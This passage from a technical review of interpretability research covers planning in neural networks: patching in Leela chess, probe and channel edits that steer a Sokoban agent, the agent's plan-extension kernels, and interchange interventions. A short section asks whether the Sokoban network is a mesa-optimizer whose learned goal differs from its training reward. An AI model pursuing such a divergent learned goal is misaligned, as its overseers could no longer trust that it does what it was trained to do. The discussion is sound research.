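The same position also shows that Leela's features do not combine in a simple way. Removing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection to the mate, raised the probability of the queen move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to an excessive weight on defence, similar to the older network's preference for safety.

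They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in each position. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features, compared with 0.2% for random features. The overlap was 1.6% when the network clearly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. This fits Cruz's finding that Leela processes rival lines largely in parallel. The comparison does not test whether two lines that share a later move also share a representation of it, because it covers different first moves without matching them by the moves that follow.

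### A move or a condition

Patching locates information that affects the choice, but Leela could represent "rook to h4" in either of two ways. It might represent the rook move in its own right, in the same way whatever sacrifice comes before it. Alternatively, the activations at h4 might encode only that one condition of a particular knight-sacrifice pattern is met. In both cases, overwriting those activations or cutting their connection to g6 would make the knight move less likely, and a probe could learn to find the square.

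Jenner and colleagues copied in activations from a board on which the tactic fails. This can show that Leela needs the activations that were replaced, but it doesn't give Leela a different plan to follow. Given a suitable pair of puzzles, an interchange intervention could test whether Leela represents the moves of a plan separately. It would take the activations for "rook to h4" from one puzzle and insert them into another in which a different first move prepares the same rook move. If the rook move has its own reusable representation, Leela should become more likely to play the first move that prepares it.

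Jenner told Filan that the team had no result in which adding vectors from the probe made Leela choose a specific different move. Subtracting the probe's direction often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. The existing experiments therefore don't settle whether Leela represents its future moves as separate parts. The shared piece-movement heads and the similar treatment of third and fifth moves do make it more plausible that some of the mechanisms are reusable.

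## Editing a decoded plan and watching what the agent does

Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent towards a chosen alternative, which Jenner and colleagues did not do with Leela. They wrote a different route into the network's memory using the vectors their probes had learned, then checked whether the agent followed it. If the agent does, the decoded plan affects behaviour, which is the third condition in their definition of planning. Edits can also show whether changing one part of a plan leaves the others intact.

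### Writing a route into the network's memory

A probe's score for a class, such as "up", is a weighted sum of the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for a square. A researcher who wants to raise that score can add the weights themselves to those numbers. If **g** is the list of numbers at the square and **w**_k is the list of weights for class k, the edit is

**g**′ = **g** + **w**_k.

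The score for class k rises by **w**_k · **w**_k, the squared length of the vector, and the score for any other class j changes by **w**_j · **w**_k. Arithmetic guarantees the rise for k, so the experiment's finding is what the agent does afterwards.

Bush and colleagues tried this on two sets of 200 hand-designed levels, each with a short route and a long one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without edits, the agent chooses the short route.

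At every step, the researchers add the vector for "never" to each square of the short route, which marks it as somewhere the agent will not walk or will not push a box. They also add a direction vector to the first square of the long route or to the box's starting square. They stop adding the direction vector once the agent has stepped onto that first square or pushed the box off its starting square. An edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route.

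The table gives the percentage of levels in which this happened, with the standard deviation over five probes. For the baseline, Bush and colleagues took vectors from untrained probes and scaled them to a similar length.

| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
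| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their results varied widely. At layer 3 in the Agent-Shortcut levels, their five success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one vector steered the agent successfully more than two thirds of the time. Random vectors may succeed because the levels offer only two routes. A random vector that disrupts every square of the short route could make the agent avoid it and take the long one.

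The trained probes are still clearly better, and they give almost the same result each time. The difference is most convincing at layer 3 on the Box-Shortcut levels, where the trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and random vectors almost never did. At layer 1 on the same levels, the gap is only 25 percentage points.

### Changes on squares that nobody edited

The researchers edit the short route and a single square of the long one, but the agent succeeds only if it completes the whole long route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded after four steps also follows the long route, including squares they did not edit. The network apparently extended the plan from the edited squares.

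This is stronger evidence than a change in the next action. An edit could make the agent step left simply by raising the final score for "left", without involving a plan. That would not explain why new arrows appear on distant squares or why the agent keeps following the long route. The result also matches what a map code predicts. However, Bush and colleagues only illustrate the change in the decoded plan. Counting how often the new arrows on unedited squares match the agent's later path would make the argument much stronger.

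They also tested the single arrow without the "never" vectors, and success fell in both sets of levels, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, while box routes depend more on the direction arrows. If so, the "never" vectors may work much like a wall across the short path, which the agent goes around as it would any other wall. In that case, the Box-Shortcut levels are the better test of whether an arrow acts as a separate part of the plan.

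Another experiment used edits to help the agent on 200 levels much like the corridor levels described earlier. The agent solves none of these levels without extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues added an arrow for the agent's future step into the corridor, an arrow for pushing the first box out of the way, or both. These edits let the agent solve levels without the extra time.

The arrow for the agent's own step contains no instruction about the box. But the agent can only walk into the corridor later if the box is not in the entrance, so editing the agent's step also changed the planned push. In layer 2, the agent arrow was highly successful and the box arrow did no better than random vectors, while in layer 3 the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2, or between layers 2 and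 3.

These edits use the same vector for "up" at any square and on any level, so the network can reuse its representation of "up" in different plans, though this is partly because it applies the same filters at every square. The parts of a plan could still be larger than single moves. If each square had a unit for every pair of consecutive pushes, the vector for "right" would activate all four pairs that start with "right", and the network could settle on whichever pair fits the walls, so the edit would still succeed.

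### Changing a single move

Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on ordinary difficult levels instead of specially designed ones. Adding a vector of fixed length can change the activations too little at one square and too much at another, so they made the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen value α. For activations **h** and a probe vector **p**, this is

**h**′ = **h** + (**p** / ‖**p**‖²) max(0, α − **h** · **p**).

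If the score **h** · **p** is already above α, the edit leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the edit sets it to α. The edit also sets the scores for the other four classes to zero, so it removes the old arrow as well as adding a new one.

On average, these edits made a box move in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time and the agent 7.1% of the time. Some failures were reasonable, because the network often did not push a box where it would get stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also reported a best-case score, which counts a position as a success if an edit towards any of the three alternative directions works without getting a box stuck. This score was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

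Making three attempts at each position would by itself raise the scores a lot. If the attempts were independent and each had the average chance of working, at least one would succeed 87% of the time for boxes and 20% of the time for the agent. The best-case scores are close to these figures, so they don't measure the chance that a particular edit will work.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares these results with edits to individual channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for every square, and manual inspection had shown that many channels each correspond to movement in one direction. In the scores below, an edit also counts as a success if the agent takes any of the alternative actions that the edit was meant to cause.

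| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

The paper concludes that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". It argues that the probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with future moves, as well as to those that drive them. This suspicion is reasonable because probes are trained to predict moves, not to find what causes them. If it is right, some of the change made by adding the probe's vector would have no effect, or would disturb other computations.

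For boxes, though, the conclusion is too strong. The two scores differ by 3.8 points and their ranges overlap. If both ranges are 95% intervals, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points, so the channels are probably better, but only slightly. The scores may also come from different levels, because the probe scores are identical to those in Taufeeque and colleagues, who worked with hard levels, whereas the later paper uses medium levels unless it states otherwise. An edit that changes a box's movement in 82.5% of positions clearly affects something causal, so the box probe is more accurately described as a mixture of causal and merely correlated channels.

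The claim has better support for the agent's own movements, where the channels score more than twice as high but still succeed only about half the time. According to the paper, this is because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was.

Bush and colleagues steered the agent's path in more than 90% of levels with the same kind of probe that scored 20.7% here, but the two percentages measure different things. Bush and colleagues counted whole levels in which the agent completed one specified route, while the single-move tests counted individual positions and accepted any of several actions. The Shortcut edits covered many squares and continued throughout the episode, on boards built to have a workable alternative. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent also walks freely before it reaches the boxes, which is when its own movement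 channels matter. The agent probes differed too, with one group's predicting the direction from which the agent enters a square and the other's predicting the direction in which it leaves. The two groups also trained separate networks, so the similarity between 80.6% and 82.5% for boxes is a coincidence.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at what happens when the edits stop. If two options were equally good, they could make the network stick to one of them. If the edited plan was worse, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent that evaluates its plans should behave like this. But the researchers note that they had edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the other squares still held information about the old plan. The Shortcut levels do not settle whether the network evaluates its plans, because the "never" vectors are applied until the end.

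### Edits that succeed or fail for the wrong reasons

An edit can fail because it disrupts the network. Bush and colleagues multiplied their vectors by a range of strengths and found that success fell when the strength was too low or too high. Adding arrows to more squares of the long route helped when the vectors were weak but reduced success when they were strong. They attribute this reduction to activations unlike any the network normally produces. Taufeeque and colleagues found that high values of α could make the agent act at random, and they searched for the best value for each probe. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a representation has no effect, unless the researchers have tried several strengths. The results in the Shortcut table all use a strength of 1, so they don't depend on this kind of tuning.

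An edit can also succeed by changing the output directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the highest success rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from editing two groups of channels that represent only the agent's next action. The second group feeds into the final part of the network, which chooses the action, so editing it is almost the same as choosing the action by hand. Ranking representations by how well they control the next move would put these channels first, although they hold no plan beyond that move.

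A less obvious problem comes from research on language models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching one direction in a network's activations can change the output even if the network does not normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden numbers,

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x),

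and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first number tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 3, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ by 2 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, so the patch adds 1 to each, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, just as if the researcher had patched h₃. The direction only seems to carry the input to the output, because the patch created that connection by making h₂, which is normally 0, nonzero.

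Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to finish sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They tried to make it answer "John" by patching information about the order of the two names. Replacing all the hidden activations of one block in layer 8 strengthened the preference for "Mary" by 8%, but patching a single direction within those activations removed 46.7% of that preference. Patching one direction can have more effect here than replacing all the activations because the full replacement leaves the dormant direction at its normal value.

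The block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in these dimensions, the effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. In a similar test on a direction in the residual stream, the effect dropped only from 140.7%, which was enough to reverse the average preference, to 127.5%. So the problem does not affect every patch, and there are ways to check for it.

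One objection is that whether a direction is real or illusory depends on how one describes the activations. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the three-number network, where rotating the coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of h₃, but they reply that doing the same in a real language model would mean mixing activations from separate components. Alternatively, the block might contain two genuine representations of the name order whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest it would have to be true of a great many blocks. Either way, the patch's success is poor evidence that the direction normally contributes to the answer.

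The Sokoban edits are less exposed to this problem because Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to predict moves. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that changed the output, and such a search is likely to find dormant connections if there are any. Still, a probe's vector can overlap with a dormant direction by accident, and some random vectors also succeeded, which shows that the agent can respond to directions with no particular meaning.

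The choice to edit the cell state adds to this concern. In the network studied in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step reduced performance by only 21%. Doing the same to the layers' outputs left the network unable to solve any level. If Bush and colleagues' network works similarly, their edits may act partly through a connection it normally uses little.

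New arrows on unedited squares are some evidence against the illusion, because a dormant connection to the output probably wouldn't produce a coherent route. A more direct check would be to copy in all the numbers at the edited squares from a run in which the agent chose the long route by itself. If the probe's vector made the agent take the long route but the full copy didn't, the vector would probably be acting through a dormant connection.

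### AI agents repeat the study

Editing was also harder than probing for the AI research agents that Du and Chung assigned to rediscover Bush and colleagues' findings. The study came out in October 2026, and Chung was also an author of Bush and colleagues' paper. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own projects, run experiments and publish papers for one another. They ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had no internet access.

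Over three runs, they recovered 75.8% of the findings overall, including 99.1% of those about probing, 63.9% of those about how plans form and change, and 60.5% of those about interventions. They usually found representations much like those in the original study, but struggled to use them in effective edits or to explain the planning process. They had already recovered 63.0% of the findings about interventions a third of the way through, and extra time did not help. Four other configurations of AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings, and none of those about interventions.

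The scoring may understate what the agents achieved. Two of the three intervention findings specify using a probe's vector and testing it on levels with a short and a long route, so an equally good experiment of a different design would lose points. On the other hand, some of the models may have seen the original paper, which came out in April 2025, because their training data extends as late as January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the models did not produce most of the findings when asked directly, and that the scoring required experimental evidence. The study is still only weak independent confirmation of the original results.

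Without a system that requires agents to stay with one project for a while and review their progress regularly, recovery fell to 57.9%, because the agents tended to start new probing projects instead of building on what they had found. The drop was particularly large for the intervention findings. Even with the system, the agents missed the discovery that the network plans in both directions.

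## Reading the planning procedure from the network's weights

Editing one arrow in the Sokoban network's plan can change the route on unedited squares, so something in the network must connect the arrows. This connection is in the weights, which determine how the activations at one tick produce those at the next. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process in *Interpreting learned search*, using the DRC(3,3) from their 2024 study, and gave the most detailed account so far of how a trained network plans. They later published the work as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the paper whose channel edits outperformed probes.

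An explanation based on weights also applies to more boards than a patching experiment, because the network uses the same weights on every board. Patching results describe only the boards that researchers tested.

### Channels that hold the arrows

The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand. In 20 channels, the activation on a square shows that the agent will push a box off that square in one direction. Ten more do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine two or more directions. These 59 are the *path channels*. Of the remaining 37, eight mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight represent only the next action, and 21 have no label.

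This is the same map code, but in individual channels rather than in directions learned by a probe. The match is imperfect because many channels store their map shifted by a square or two, and some represent the move with a strongly negative number.

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current positions of objects and the agent's later moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66% for the box channels, 51% for the agent channels and 48% for the combined ones. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot describe a plan that is still forming or a route that the network has rejected. However, the unlabelled channels reached 40%, so they may differ less from the others than the grouping suggests.

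To find where the network stores its plan between moves, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory in some channels at every step. They replaced those channels' activations with the ones the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory. This removed any information the network had built up over several steps but kept what it can compute within one.

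| Channels that lost their memory | Drop in solve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 ± 2.8 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 ± 1.9 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 ± 2.4 |

The last row is the important comparison because it uses equal numbers of channels, whereas erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37 whatever they contain. The path channels still matter about four times as much. Even without any memory in its path channels, the network did not fail completely, presumably because it can find simple routes from scratch within one step. The 10.5% also shows that the other channels carry something useful from one move to the next.

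### How a route grows

The network starts a route at both ends, the box and the target. Its encoder consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear step between them, so the researchers could multiply their weights with those of the next layer to get 9 × 9 filters. These filters show directly which objects on the board activate each channel. For example, the filters for "box right" activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target.

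From there, the recurrent layers lengthen each segment using small grids of weights called kernels. Ignoring the gates and the other two directions, their effect on the "right" channel is roughly

right(x, y) ← a·[right(x − 1, y) + right(x + 1, y)] + b·[down(x, y − 1) + down(x + 1, y)] − w·down(x, y) − s(x, y),

where x counts columns from the left and y counts rows from the top.

The terms with weight *a* are the linear extension kernels. If the plan includes a rightward push from the previous square, the box arrives at the current square and can keep going, which extends the route forward. If the plan includes a rightward push from the next square, the box could have come from the current square, which extends the route backward. The terms with weight *b* are the turn kernels, which let a route switch between down and right. Since *a* is larger than *b*, routes tend to run straight and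 turn only when they can go no further.

The term with weight *w* makes the directions on each square suppress one another, so a small advantage grows until only one direction is left. Finally, *s* stands for the negative signals that stop a route at walls, targets and other boxes.

Pruning needs no separate mechanism, because the extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones. When a segment runs into a wall, a negative value at its end travels back along it and erases the arrows one by one.

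The following board shows these parts working together. The outer edge is all wall, and the agent starts at a1.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | agent | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

Pushing the box right leads to a dead end at d2, while pushing it down twice and then right twice solves the level. For simplicity, suppose that each tick extends a segment by one square. (The real network updates three layers per tick, so it can go further.)

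| Tick | Segment going right | Segments going down from the box and back from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | → on b2 | ↓ on b2 and → on c4 |
| 1 | → on c2 | ↓ on b3 and → on b4, so the two segments now meet |
| 2 | → on d2, facing the outer wall | The turn kernels strengthen the arrows on b3 and b4 |
| 3 | A negative value erases → on d2 | The arrows on b2 and c4 get stronger too |
| 4 | The negative value reaches c2 | No change |
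| 5 | The negative value reaches b2, where ↓ wins | The plan is ↓ on b2 and b3, → on b4 and c4 |

The route comes from rules that each involve only neighbouring squares, so the network never needs to represent "down, down, right, right" as a whole.

### Testing the mechanisms

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition on a board with two equally good routes: down then right, and right then down. Both routes appeared within the first few ticks. By the end of the second step, "down" had won on the box's square because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the "right" ones. When the researchers set the kernels between these two groups of channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

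To study pruning, the researchers built a 20 × 20 level in which the segment growing back from the target reaches a fork. The segment first continues straight up, turns right and hits a wall. The negative value from the wall then spreads back to the fork, and the segment takes the other branch and connects with the segment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

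They repeated this intervention on transitions from 512 levels, choosing cases in which an arrow had lost more than half its strength in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, which hold more distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels. The researchers attribute the gap to negative values in short-term channels also taking part in the competition and helping to avoid positions where a box gets stuck. This explanation is plausible, but it means that pruning accounts for only about half of the selected short-term cases. The test also doesn't show how often the network changes its plan for other reasons.

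To turn a plan into an action, the network copies the box arrows into the agent channels. For instance, it shifts a "down" arrow one square up, because the agent must stand there to push the box down. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. Another four channels then pick out the arrow on the agent's current square, and four more spread it across the board for the final part of the network to use. After each move, kernels that detect the agent and boxes in their new positions erase the arrow the agent just followed.

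### Two moves on one square

A map with one arrow per square can't represent two boxes that leave the same square in different directions. The network handles this with two sets of path channels. The short-term channels are accurate for about the next ten steps, and the long-term channels cover later moves. Together they predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%, meaning that more than 95% of the time, a square where the move will happen has a higher activation than one where it won't.

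Suppose the agent plans to push one box right from a square soon and another box down from the same square later. The long-term "down" channel is active on that square well before the second push. It sends a signal to the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel blocks the signal by keeping a gate closed. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the short-term "right" channel becomes inactive on that square, the gate opens, and "down" becomes the short-term plan. Directions compete only within the short-term channels, so the later move can stay active in the long-term channel until then.

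The network therefore roughly distinguishes earlier moves from later ones, in addition to the order implied by following the arrows. But it does not have a numbered slot for every step. If three boxes had to leave one square in three different directions, two of the moves would have to be stored in the long-term channels, and the published mechanism does not specify which of those two would go first.

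A larger gap in the account is the order in which the agent moves different boxes. The network plans for each box separately, but the agent sometimes follows part of the plan for one box, then part of the plan for another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how it decides when to switch. Since solving many Sokoban levels depends on moving the boxes in the right order, the account explains individual routes much better than complete solutions.

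### Larger boards and other training runs

If the network builds routes from local rules, the same rules should build longer routes on larger boards. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and its final part accepts only that size. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced that part, which has about 800,000 weights, with a 135-weight probe that predicts the next action with 77.9% accuracy. The network could then handle boards with two to three times the area.

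On much larger boards the plan fades, and the network can't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. The extension kernels suggest a reason. If each square passes on 80% of its activation, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the share to 96% per square, which leaves 54% after the same distance. (The 80% is only an illustration.)

When the researchers tried this with a factor of 1.2, the network solved a 16 × 16 zigzag level that it had previously failed, as well as similar levels up to 25 × 25. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork, but an appendix reports that it succeeded at 1.2 and got stuck at 1.4. Too large a factor could plausibly cause problems, because activations that grow with distance might sustain bad routes as well as good ones.

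It is impressive that multiplying some of a network's weights by a constant, a change chosen on the basis of the mechanism, lets it plan on a board with 16 times the area of those it trained on. But the evidence comes from a few specially designed levels. The researchers scaled all the kernels that act on the layers' outputs, and scaling only those for the path channels worked less well, so some of the improvement must come from connections that the account does not cover.

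The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In all five, they found between 28 and 38 channels for box and agent movements, with similar forward and backward extension kernels for all four directions. Most of the networks also had the pattern of competing directions.

### How much of the reuse is learned

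These findings are the best evidence yet for a compositional plan code. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a system's processes to operate on the parts of its representations, and the extension kernels do this. They treat a "right" arrow the same way whatever plan it belongs to. The kernels also help settle whether the network has a separate unit for each pair of consecutive pushes, which probing left open. In the mechanism described here, a turn arises from two direction channels and a kernel that connects them.

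The obvious objection is that the designers built the reuse into the network by giving it convolutions. Earlier researchers chose convolutions for planning networks because they provide this reuse. In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), each channel stands for one action, and the kernel weights act as the probabilities of moving from one square to another. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that this makes those probabilities the same at every position. *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions* (2022) explains that such networks can use one transition rule throughout, even though a board with obstacles does not look the same when shifted.

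The objection is right about reuse across squares, but the architecture leaves much to training. A convolution ensures that a channel means the same thing on every square, but training determines what it means. Training produced many channels for single directions, though it could have produced channels for corners or corridors. The network also had to learn an extension rule for each direction separately, since a convolution does not tie "up" to "left", and it learned similar rules for all four. The division into moves therefore seems to be learned, even though the sharing between squares is not. Testing this properly would require a similar analysis of an agent without convolutions. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a transformer, or a recurrent network without a grid, might learn a different algorithm.

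The path channels are also less cleanly divided by direction than the diagram of arrows suggests, because nearly half of them combine several directions. The researchers' informal notes describe one channel that responds to rightward pushes and also becomes strongly negative on a square when the agent has to go down, then right, then up. Another represents pushes to the right only if they end on a target. These two look more like units for familiar combinations than for reusable single moves. The network probably uses a mixture of both, relying mainly on single directions.

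The researchers believe that the 21 unlabelled channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, but they also report that the unlabelled channels are sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. They suspect that these channels contain heuristics for choosing between routes. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for no obvious reason. Routes also tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, which the known kernels do not explain. This gap in the explanation matters because good planning should make the most difference on the hardest levels.

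Filling this gap would take much more manual work, and the researchers have suggested using the network as a test case for automating that work. Language models can already interpret some weights, but *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that the models relied mostly on the input layer when reading small game-playing networks. Most of the Sokoban procedure is in the recurrent kernels, which come after the input layer.

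### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training optimises a network by searching for weights that earn more reward. A mesa-optimizer is a product of training that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and its goal may differ from the one that training rewarded.

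The group had called the network a mesa-optimizer in their 2024 summary for general readers, largely because it plays better with more computing time. The newer claim rests on the network's internal parts. The path channels contain plans, the extension kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, and the strength of the arrows determines which route the network keeps. The researchers treat that strength as a value function, an estimate of how good each option is.

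This last step is the weakest. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partial routes already in its memory. One was longer than the other, but each was two squares short of the target. The network extended both and chose the longer one because that route reached the target with higher activation. The arrows apparently do not encode route length, although the agent loses 0.1 points of reward for every step. The researchers see this as a harmless difference between the learned goal and the training reward. The behavior could equally be a shortcut for the same goal, since growing routes from both ends will usually complete a short one first.

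*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes what the group found as "sort of a value function". The group defines search as picking the best of several plans, and the network does a limited form of this. It can represent two routes for a box at once and discard one, which is evidence against the group's earlier, low-confidence conclusion that it does not search. It also predicts one consequence of a plan, that a box will hit a wall, and rejects the plan for that reason. But there is no sign yet that it compares complete solutions for all four boxes.

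Whether this deserves the name depends on how broadly one defines it. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network from 2023, where this line of research began. The network was trained on 9 × 9 mazes and also ran on a 33 × 33 one, where it appeared to work by filling in dead ends. The write-up calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but considers its range of goals too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network does more, since it has to choose between routes and revise them as boxes move. But its goals are also limited to getting boxes onto targets. The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model", which is more cautious than the slides and fits the evidence better.

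## Swapping single steps between plans to test a proposed algorithm

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* inferred an algorithm from a network's weights. Researchers can also start by proposing an algorithm that the network might be following, then check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into a general method. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to part of the network's activations, and changing that part always has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.

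### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and researchers suspect that it adds x and y first. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and its output is S + z. They must also guess where the network stores S, say at location L.

The researchers run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base value of S with its source value changes the output from 6 to (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. In the network, they copy the activations at L from the source run into the base run, then run the remaining layers. If the network outputs 12, the swap worked as predicted. If L contained only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L contained the whole sum, it would be 15. In ordinary activation patching, all three results would be evidence that L matters, but only 12 supports the algorithm.

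Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(b; L ← s) = A(b; S ← s)].

Here b and s are the base and source inputs of each of the n pairs. N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

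Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper used a stricter score, based on the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members worked. It tested language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an early language model that got 88% of the answers right, had sizeable groups for most of the variables tested. The groups were much smaller for a recurrent network that got only 46% right. Probes could decode one variable, the relation between two noun phrases, at almost every location tested in BERT, but swaps worked well at only a few locations.

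### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps store other variables. Copying whole neurons then moves the wrong information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1.8.

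The hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Copying the first hidden number from the second run into the first gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "no". It should output "yes" if that number stood for the first input. If the researchers undo the rotation before the swap and redo it afterwards, they exchange exactly the first input. The sum becomes 1.88, and the network outputs "yes".

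*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. If **h**_b and **h**_s are the activations in the base and source runs, R is a rotation and P keeps k chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the swapped activations are

**h**′ = R⁻¹(R**h**_b − PR**h**_b + PR**h**_s).

Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose k in advance, although a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k too.

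Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. They proposed that the network first checks each pair separately. For the two variables that hold the results of these checks, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, compared with at most 73% when they matched the variables to groups of whole neurons. They measured these scores on the same data they used to train the rotation. Later studies usually test on held-out swaps. For example, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trained on 10,000 swaps and tested on another 1,000.

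They also used DAS on BERT and found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The variable for whether two objects match did not split this way. If DAS finds a variable for an agent's whole plan, a second rotation could show whether it contains separate moves.

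### Swapping the second move

The agent from the earlier example has 64 possible three-move plans. The proposed algorithm computes three moves from the board, M₁, M₂ and M₃, then carries them out in order. On the base board the plan is up, right, right (URR), and on the source board it is down, left, left (DLL). If we replace the base board's M₂ with the source board's, the algorithm outputs up, left, right (ULR).

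An agent with a slot code does this because its pattern for the base plan, URR, is U₁ + R₂ + R₃. Replacing the second slot gives U₁ + L₂ + R₃, the pattern for ULR.

In the holistic code, the two runs differ in only two units, the one for URR and the one for DLL. Copying both makes the agent follow DLL. Copying just one leaves both plans active or neither, so no choice of units makes the agent follow ULR.

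An agent that replans at every step goes up, works out its route again from the board, and then goes right twice. The new route replaces the swapped move before the agent can use it.

If we try every pair of plans, these agents get the following scores:

| Agent | Path after the swap | IIA, all pairs | IIA, pairs where the path should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot code | ULR | 100% | 100% |
| Holistic code, both units copied | DLL | 6.25% | 6.25% |
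| Replans at every step | URR | 25% | 0% |

The replanning agent scores 25% without responding to the swap, because a quarter of the pairs have the same second move. Researchers should therefore report the score for pairs whose second moves differ.

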